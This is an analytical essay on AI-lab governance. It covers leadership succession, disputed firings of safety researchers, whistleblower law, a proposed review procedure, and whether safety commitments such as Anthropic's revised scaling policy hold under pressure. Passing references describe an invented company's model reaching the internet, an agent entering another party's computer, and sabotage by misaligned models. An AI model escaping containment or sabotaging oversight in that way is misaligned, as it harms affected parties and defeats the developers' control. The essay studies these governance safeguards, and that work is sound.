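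If Sam Altman left OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the directors and the directors would choose the next chief executive, so nobody would inherit control. But OpenAI has not said publicly who would be acting chief executive in the meantime, or for how long. After Altman's removal and return in 2023, the board may well have a plan, and it would lose little by announcing that one exists.

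Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Alphabet's management could replace Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, without a stockholder vote. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of its votes through shares with extra votes, and neither is chief executive. The sudden loss of Google DeepMind's head or Alphabet's chief executive therefore would not change who controls Alphabet. Alphabet does not publish the names of emergency successors for either post.

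Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of its votes, so his death would raise all three parts of succession at once. Before going public in 2012, the company, then called Facebook, warned investors that if he died, control could pass to a successor he had designated. Meta's directors could appoint an acting chief executive the same day, but whoever inherited the votes could replace the directors. Investors don't know who would inherit them, or whether the board has ever discussed the choice of chief executive with that person.

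xAI has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. SpaceX's own share sale concentrated power with Musk, according to The Jerusalem Post's report. Replacing the person who runs xAI from day to day would be simple as long as Musk was there to do it. xAI has published no emergency plan for a day when he is not.

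## When a dismissed employee says the reason was safety

When an AI company dismisses a safety researcher, people may dispute why it acted, though not who runs it. Her managers say she broke a rule, and she says they are punishing her for raising an alarm. If the alarm was justified, the danger remains after she leaves. Colleagues who don't know the real reason for her dismissal may also keep their own worries to themselves.

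Both sides can be partly right. In the invented company, the head of safety stopped a training run on Saturday, and the chief executive dismissed her on Sunday for exceeding her powers. She may have had no authority to stop the run even though the model was dangerous, or she may have been wrong about the model and still have a good legal claim, because the law often protects a reasonable belief even when it is mistaken.

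The evidence is usually confidential. It may consist of private messages, security logs and test results from an unreleased model. The company has lawful reasons not to publish these, and the employee has probably signed an agreement not to, so outsiders can only compare a short statement from each.

### At-will employment and retaliation

Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", which means that either side can end the job at any time, without giving a reason or having a good one. But the company can't dismiss someone for an illegal reason, such as race or retaliation.

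An employee who claims retaliation generally has to prove that she did something the law protects, that her employer then took action against her, and that what she did contributed to the employer's action. In California, an employee who proves this usually wins unless the employer shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

A company may lose a retaliation claim even if the employee it dismissed did break a rule. Suppose six employees forwarded confidential documents and the company dismissed only the one who had complained to a regulator. She broke the rule, but the comparison suggests that the company dismissed her because she complained. Timing is weaker evidence because safety staff at an AI developer may raise concerns every week, and almost any dismissal would then come soon after one.

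### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions and wrote that she would discuss a leaving date if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

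Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the paper overlooked relevant research and that Gebru's team had submitted it too late for proper review. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Google reviewed the episode and changed some procedures but did not publish its findings. No court decided whether Gebru had resigned or whether Google had held her paper to a stricter standard than others.

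The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 dismissal from OpenAI was about secrecy. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, but could not establish what they had allegedly leaked. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers*.

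In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a planning document for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said he had earlier sent directors a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had received a formal warning for it. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

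If his account is accurate, the memo contributed to the dismissal even if he also broke a confidentiality rule. Nobody independent has published a finding on whether it did, or on whether the document contained secrets. He might have had no legal claim in any case, because weak security is not necessarily illegal.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026 is better documented, mainly because the three published their answers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini's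 *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak and colleagues write that he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

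Wang's case was about her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. This is the easiest of the three accounts to check, because her request to IT and her message to the executive should both have left records.

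OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and it is hard to tell which once the messages are gone.

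OpenAI had tolerated some public criticism. In September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). This is weak evidence against the idea that OpenAI dismissed him simply for speaking out, but it is irrelevant to whether his contact with METR broke a rule.

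The public still doesn't know which policy each researcher allegedly broke, whether any secret reached an outsider, or whether OpenAI tolerated the same conduct from other staff. Twenty House Democrats asked the company on 29 October what the three had shared and with whom. The researchers also heard rumours of an allegation about a board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them.

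### What the law protects

California has the most specific protection now in force. Its *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an accountant who notices that the company has cancelled its safety tests may not. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

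The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the statute or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is enforceable under the statute, so a researcher who reports a breach of it has a stronger case than one who reports a breach of the older Preparedness Framework.

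Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, this part of SB 53 might not help him, although he could try to show that his internal warnings were the real reason.

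Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the summary about it. Quarterly summaries are useful for spotting patterns but far too slow for an urgent warning.

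An employee who sues successfully can recover her legal fees, and she can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. Staff not covered by SB 53 can still use California's general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as covering all industries and employees. But that law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

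Devin Kim's case against xAI may show how far California's older law reaches. Kim, a former engineering leader, alleges that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, when Kim was about to present to the company's leaders on safety. His lawsuit argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI and its parent, SpaceX, had not commented when the report appeared.

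A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say it is unclear whether current law would have protected someone who warned a government body about the Hugging Face break-in before it happened. Under the bill, an employee who won her case could get her job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

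Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and a year later it had not left committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That gave the protections their best chance so far of becoming law, but in August they were still a proposal.

### What companies promise

In January 2026 OpenAI published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation and covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers less than nine months later. That doesn't prove that it broke the policy, but a promise not to retaliate can't settle a dispute in which the company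 denies retaliating, so somebody has to decide whether it did.

Other developers have published less. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said their policies were not public. Anthropic has published a narrower policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic commits to checking its compliance through internal and external reviews, but AIWI had no details of what those reviews measure.

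Good internal channels matter because employees tend to try them first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their policies, cites data showing that three-quarters of award recipients in the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisations. These recipients may not be typical, but a company that ignores or punishes internal reports should still expect some of those reports to reach a regulator.

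### Help before the final ruling

A court can take years to decide a retaliation claim, and by then the employee has probably found other work. Some laws therefore provide help before the court decides.

| Law | When early help is available | What the employee can get |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US listed companies) | Investigators find reasonable cause to believe the claim | An order to reinstate her during any appeal |
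| Energy Reorganization Act (US nuclear industry) | A judge recommends a ruling in her favour after a hearing | An order to reinstate her before the final decision |
| SB 53 (California AI developers) | A court finds reasonable cause to believe the claim | A temporary court order |
| Employment Rights Act (Britain) | A tribunal finds that the claim is likely to succeed | Her job back, or pay until the final ruling |

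Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it could cover someone at a publicly traded AI developer who reports that the company misled investors about safety.

Reinstatement under the act is less reliable than it looks. David Welch, the finance chief of a small Virginia bank, lost his job in 2002 after questioning its accounts. A Labor Department judge ruled for him in 2004 and later ordered the bank to reinstate him. The bank refused, and a federal court declined to enforce the order. The department's review board reversed the ruling in 2007, and an appeals court upheld the reversal. The bank's refusal denied Welch the interim help the law had promised him, but it also kept the bank from having to take back an executive who eventually lost his case.

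Employees rarely win these cases. The law professor Richard Moberly examined the act's first three years and found that investigators decided for the employee in 3.6 per cent of cases and judges in 6.5 per cent. These figures don't reliably show how many employees suffered retaliation, because they leave out settlements and many claims failed for legal reasons, such as missing the filing deadline or working for a company the act did not cover. They are still good evidence that a dismissed researcher can't count on a legal victory.

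Britain's rule is a better model for a company because it protects the employee's income without forcing the two sides to work together. The employee must apply within seven days of the dismissal, and the tribunal quickly estimates her chances of winning. If she seems likely to win and the employer won't take her back, it has to keep paying her until the final ruling, and she keeps the money even if she loses. Google DeepMind's staff in London can already use this rule if they qualify as whistleblowers.

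Under American nuclear law, the Labor Department decides whether a company retaliated, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines the danger the employee reported. The commission must not delay action on a substantial hazard because a retaliation claim is pending. It also must not treat a finding of no retaliation as evidence that the plant is safe.

### A possible review procedure

An AI developer could combine these ideas in its employment contracts. The clause would take effect when the developer dismisses someone who made a recorded safety report in the previous year and that person asks for a review within seven days. Requiring an earlier record makes it harder to invent a safety concern after losing the job. The record could be as simple as an email to a manager.

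| Time after the request | Step | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Put the dismissal on hold, start paid leave, remove access and preserve records | Company's chief lawyer |
| 2 days | State in writing the rule and the conduct at issue | Manager who wants the dismissal |
| 5 days | Reply and name witnesses | Employee |
| 7 days | Report on whether the danger needs immediate action | Independent technical expert |
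| 30 days | Decide whether the safety report contributed to the dismissal | Independent reviewer |

If the reviewer misses the deadline, the paid leave continues and the board must appoint a replacement within a week, so the company gains nothing from delay. If the employee misses her own deadline, the reviewer can decide without her reply, which prevents her from extending her pay by staying silent.

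The cost in salaries is modest. Thirty days' pay for someone who earns $600,000 a year is about $49,000, so twenty reviews a year would cost roughly $1 million. Employees can have much more at stake in shares. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which later backed down. The contract should therefore let shares continue to vest during the review and forbid the company from making payment conditional on the employee's silence.

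If the reviewer finds retaliation, the employee should choose between returning and receiving a fixed sum, perhaps a year's pay and shares. A head of safety can hardly work for a chief executive who tried to get rid of her, and the company could make her return miserable without breaking any rule. The employee must also keep the right to sue, or the company could use the procedure as a cheap way to avoid court.

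In the invented company, the reviewer would first ask whether the head of safety had the authority to stop the run. This might take an hour to answer if the company had a written halt rule. Otherwise, the chief executive could reasonably argue that stopping the run was a breach, and the head of safety could reasonably argue that it was her job. The technical expert would meanwhile examine how the model reached the internet. If the danger was real, the run should stop again, whatever the reviewer decides about the head of safety.

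At OpenAI, a reviewer could have checked Wang's request to IT and compared Korbak's messages to METR with the rules in force when he sent them. It would have been harder to find out whether colleagues had done the same without being punished. A finding against the researchers might even have helped OpenAI, because remaining staff would have known which conduct to avoid.

### Leaks, weak performers and friendly reviewers

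A company that suspects an employee of leaking secrets will not want her in the building for another month, so the procedure lets it remove her access within minutes. She needs her income during the review but doesn't need access to the model. She also needs to know what she is accused of, so the reviewer can read sensitive documents at the company's offices and give her a summary detailed enough for her to respond. The duty to preserve records must cover her too, so she should turn off disappearing messages for work conversations.

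Clear rules on what researchers may share could prevent many such disputes. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive details from documents before sending them out, but each relied on his own judgement of what was sensitive. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A company could promise an answer within two working days to any request to share a document, and treat written permission as a complete defence. An unanswered request would have to count as refused, because disclosure cannot be undone, but it should go to someone more senior.

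Some poor performers will probably file safety reports to protect themselves, but they would gain only a month's pay if the company could show that their poor performance came first, for example with an earlier performance review. The procedure should also cover dismissals that seem to have nothing to do with safety. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. It cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). A company must be able to act on a genuine complaint of that kind, and the colleague who made it also deserves a fair and private hearing. The reviewer would need experience with such cases as well as with AI.

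The hardest objection to answer is that management will choose reviewers who agree with it. A law firm that hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient. The board could instead consult the staff and approve a list of five reviewers when there is no dispute. In each case, the company and the employee would strike one name apiece, and the reviewer would be drawn at random from the remaining three. Reviewers would receive a fixed fee and could do no other work for the company in the two years before or after the review.

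The company should also publish how many reviews it held each year and how many the employee won, although a handful of results won't show whether the reviewers are fair. If one in five claims is justified and the reviewers are fair, employees still have a 33 per cent chance of losing all of the first five reviews. The chance of losing all of the first twenty is about 1 per cent, but a company might take a decade to hold that many. Until then, short summaries of the decisions, with names and secrets removed, would be better evidence.

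## Whether commitments hold when they become costly

A company that promises dismissed researchers an independent review has to keep that promise while its managers are angry with the researchers. Most crisis procedures are likewise easy for a board to adopt but much harder to follow when somebody needs them.

Commitments fail in four ways. A company can rewrite one before having to keep it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause training. People with the power to override a plan can set it aside when it is supposed to apply, as the Swiss authorities did when the bank Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023. Staff can try to carry out a rule and fail, as when OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026. Or a plan may not fit the event, as the oil industry found in Alaska in 1989.

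These failures need different remedies. Notice periods and extra votes can protect a halt rule from hasty amendment, but they won't repair a faulty switch, and a working switch won't help if the rule covers the wrong kind of event.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company called it a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

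Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a security standard, ASL-3, meant to stop most thieves but not a state programme aimed at the company. Anthropic committed to "pause training until we have implemented" this standard if a model in training became as capable as one that required it and the protection wasn't ready. More dangerous models would need a stronger standard, ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined.

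In a footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund trace the footnote back to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency", and find that the second version broadened it. The promise to pause had therefore always been conditional, but many people read it as firm and Anthropic did not correct them.

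Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, moved the stronger safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and added, "But we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic's main stated reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that a company that must stop once it declares a model dangerous has an incentive not to make that declaration.

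On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It would not have forced a pause, because the company already had ASL-3 security. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement to make that case.

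Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, differs from the 2025 version on several points that matter in a crisis.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training until the security standard is in place | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals can show that they have contained the risk |
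| A careless rival | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic follows its own plan, and stronger measures remain recommendations |
| Approval to go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the case relies heavily on the risks rivals already create |
| Published evidence | Summaries of reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, and public safety goals |
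| Preparation for emergencies | Procedures and exercises, including for a pause in training | No equivalent promise |

The two conditions for a required delay will rarely hold. Because the leading American developers are so close together, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no other developer is close to it. It will also rarely have strong evidence that every close rival is careful. In the most likely situation, a tight race with at least one careless competitor, the policy does not require a delay. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision to its discretion.

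The missing exercises are a smaller loss, but their absence is odd because a company that has just made pausing a matter of judgement has more need to practise pausing. Anthropic may have moved the promise to run them to the separate framework it keeps for legal compliance.

Within nine months of the rewrite, Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", referring to the more demanding of the two research thresholds (quoted by Zinner, 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). That threshold concerns automated research doubling the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic based its finding on the models it expects to build, not on those it already has. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold and required at least ASL-4 security for it, which meant protection against theft by states. Under that version, Anthropic would have had to build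 the protection, invoke the footnote or stop.

Anthropic did slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that November's six-week delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. So the company dropped its promise and then did some of what the promise might have required. This is good evidence that its leaders take the risk seriously, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they had less money or a rival were further ahead, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it without showing anyone that the weights are secure.

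### The critics' case, and what replaced the pause

Williams and Freund make the case against the change carefully, although they ended up mildly in favour of it. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have signalled to governments that the danger was serious, which a report admitting high risk will not do if the company carries on. Other developers copied Anthropic's framework and may now copy its retreat. Some people had lost all trust in the company's commitments. And if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation than it had by that spring.

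In place of the pause, Anthropic offered more information. Its risk reports cover some models it uses only internally, and in them it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the policy says are not hard commitments. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October.

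That is real progress, and it came nearly three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result, and missing the goal would only have embarrassed the company. Williams and Freund worry that it will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of one of its main risk assessments by Claude, the company's own model. That review may be a useful check on the reasoning, but it is hardly independent.

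OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

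These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They also work badly if several companies adopt them. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and a careless developer scores 40. Three careful companies that score 90 could each drop to 41 and still be more protective than the careless one. Each could argue that its own change added little danger, even though the three changes together added a lot.

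### When changing a rule is not a failure

The best reply to the critics is that a company should change a bad rule, and that doing so openly is more honest than leaving in place a promise nobody intends to honour. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. It could have left the promise in place and used the footnote, but that would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred that it drop the promise and explain why.

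This argument is partly right. A policy that staff privately expect the company to break is worse than none, because outsiders rely on it. But a company could use the same argument to justify any retreat it announced politely, so the argument needs some limits.

One question is whether the company had learned anything new. Anthropic's main reason for the change, that careless rivals might gain from its restraint, was not new in 2026, since the footnote had anticipated it. The difficulty of complying was newer. Williams and Freund cite Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describing how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and claiming that the very highest security standards are not yet achievable. This difficulty is a fair reason to revise a security requirement, but a poorer reason to give up the promise to stop if the requirement can't be met, because the promise existed for that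 case.

It also matters whether revisions ever make the rules stricter. Anthropic's record is mixed. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the number of employees guaranteed an unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200, because some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely. The same update narrowed the threshold for automated research so that steady progress would no longer count, even if it would have slowed without AI tools. Anthropic still declared the narrower threshold met four months later.

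In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month limit. Its new policy extended the limit to six months, on the ground that rushed tests were worse. The reason was plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but deadlines would not constrain a company that extended each one it missed.

Advance notice is the easiest safeguard to add. Version 2.2 committed the company to publishing changes before they took effect, while version 3.4 allows publication on the same day. A company could bring stricter rules into force at once but delay looser ones by 90 days, publishing its reasons at the start of that period. Outsiders could then object before the change took effect, and a board couldn't loosen a rule in time for a launch the following week.

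### A plan the Swiss authorities had ready

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made the largest banks prepare for their own failure. The plan for Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, was to rebuild its capital while it stayed open by wiping out its shareholders and turning certain bonds into shares. When customers withdrew their money in March 2023, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had this plan ready to use over the weekend of the 18th and 19th.

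The authorities chose a merger. UBS, the country's largest bank, bought Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs, and the government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on some of the assets. An emergency ordinance removed the shareholders' right to vote on the deal. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, found in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that the resolution plan had been a workable alternative. FINMA's own report, *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), also describes the plan as ready.

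The plan failed for reasons other than a lack of preparation. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that following it would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Nobody had used such a plan on a bank of that size, and two American banks had collapsed in the previous ten days. The Financial Stability Board also identified legal difficulties in converting bonds across borders, especially under US securities law.

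She may have been right, but there is no way to check. The plan was useful even though it wasn't used, because the authorities could have fallen back on it if UBS had backed out. But investors who saw the authorities avoid using the plan have less reason to believe that they would use one for UBS, which is now much larger.

Swiss law allowed FINMA to carry out the plan but did not oblige it to. An AI developer's halt procedure can have the same weakness. In the invented company, the directors might have a full procedure for stopping the run but, on Sunday evening, prefer a compromise in which the head of research moves the run to a safer network and continues it. This would not break a procedure that allows the board to order a halt but does not require it to.

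### Making supervisors act

American banking law tries to remove supervisors' choice to delay action against a failing bank. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. In any given month, closing a bank looked worse than waiting, a problem known as time inconsistency. In 1991 Congress introduced prompt corrective action, which uses a bank's capital (its assets minus its debts) to determine what supervisors must do.

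A bank whose capital falls below the required level must submit a plan for restoring it, and the law restricts the bank's growth. The restrictions tighten as capital falls. Once tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, drops to 2 per cent of assets, supervisors normally have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document that another course would work better.

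Regulators applied the rule to hundreds of banks during the financial crisis. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the fund that insures deposits. Every bank that went through the rule's process because of low capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were comparable to those at failed banks that had never gone through the process.

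The problem was mostly the trigger, reported capital, which falls only after loans have gone bad and the bank has admitted it. A bank that reports assets of 100 and debts of 98 has just reached the 2 per cent limit, so supervisors step in. If its loans are really worth 10 less than it reports, its assets are worth 90, and supervisors who followed the law exactly have acted too late to prevent a gap of 8 that somebody has to cover.

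The comparison of failed banks leaves out any that the rule saved, so it can't show that the rule was useless. Regulators told the Government Accountability Office that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The office wanted regulators to consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier, and did not recommend a return to discretion.

AI developers could easily repeat this mistake, because dangerous abilities may show up in a company's internal work well before it is ready to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If METR is right and this was the threshold Anthropic declared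 in November, the declaration came almost four months late, and a rule requiring a halt once a crossing is declared would not have applied during those months.

### Plans that reassure more than they guide

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studies plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle, which he calls "fantasy documents". Organisations write them partly to persuade the public, regulators and themselves that they have a danger under control. The planners may believe what they write. They often assume that a much larger event will resemble something they have managed before.

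One of Clarke's cases is the oil spill plan for Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the pipeline terminal there, had a detailed, state-approved plan. It covered a spill of 200,000 barrels, which Alyeska considered very unlikely. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled about 260,000 barrels.

The barge that carried the equipment was out of service, and help took about fourteen hours to arrive instead of the promised five. That delay was a failure to carry out the plan, but the plan would have fallen short even if the barge had sailed at once. Crews had cleaned up small spills in sheltered water, but nobody had ever recovered most of a spill that size from the open sea, and the equipment to do it did not exist. The plan had helped to reassure the people who allowed the tankers to sail.

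Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework contains a similar passage. It said that if the company could not secure a dangerous model by any other means, "we will delete model weights", though it added that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary". The policy didn't specify who would delete the most valuable thing the company owned, how quickly, or what would happen to the customers using it, so the promise probably did more to reassure readers than to guide staff.

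Frameworks also leave out some risks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework listed cyberattacks as an ability under continuing assessment, and version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. The incidents that led to that summer's halts occurred within months of the removal. Version 3.4 covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but it focuses on sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. It gave Anthropic's engineers little help with an agent that had entered someone else's computer.

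Companies can accept Clarke's argument and still plan for events they have never seen. The argument suggests checking whether anyone has ever done each step in a plan at the scale the plan requires. If nobody has, the company can test the step on something smaller, or admit in the plan that it doesn't know whether the step would work, which would make the plan more useful though less reassuring.

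### What makes commitments last

Outsiders have to be able to see when a company breaks a commitment. A company that does so in private faces no penalty and may not even notice the breach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good, which is reasonable as long as someone else examines the decisions.

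Visible promises can also help a company hire. Amodei writes that he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. The effect may well be strong, but a company gets the benefit by announcing a practice, and recruits have usually signed their contracts before they learn whether it will last. Nobody has shown that Anthropic found hiring harder after February.

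A second body's consent is a stronger protection when that body has different interests. Directors who all depend on a launch will tend to agree about it. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, are better placed to refuse a risk report that relies heavily on what rivals do. But the amendment clause in version 3.4 of the policy weakens this protection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, so the board could delete the trust's right of approval over the trustees' objections.

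The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so its powers are unlikely to be reduced without its consent while relations are good. The trust would be much less safe in a dispute, especially as the founders may be able to overrule it with the employees' help. Anthropic could fix this with one sentence requiring the trust's consent to any such reduction.

Some overrides are justified, so a procedure should allow them but make them uncomfortable by requiring the people responsible to publish what they set aside, who decided and why. The Swiss government had to defend the merger in public, and a parliamentary commission spent more than a year investigating how the authorities had handled the bank. Neither changed the outcome, but they left a record that people can use to judge the next government that says a plan is too dangerous to use. Some of an AI developer's reasons may be too sensitive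 to publish right away, but the company can still disclose immediately that it has overridden a rule.

Automatic execution helps most when the main danger is hesitation. It suits halting a training run better than dismissing a chief executive, which requires someone to judge the complaint. It also fails if the equipment fails. A simpler approach would be for permission to train a model to expire every 30 days unless the board renewed it after reading the latest safety results. The run would then stop if the board was too divided or distracted to renew it, or was unable to meet.

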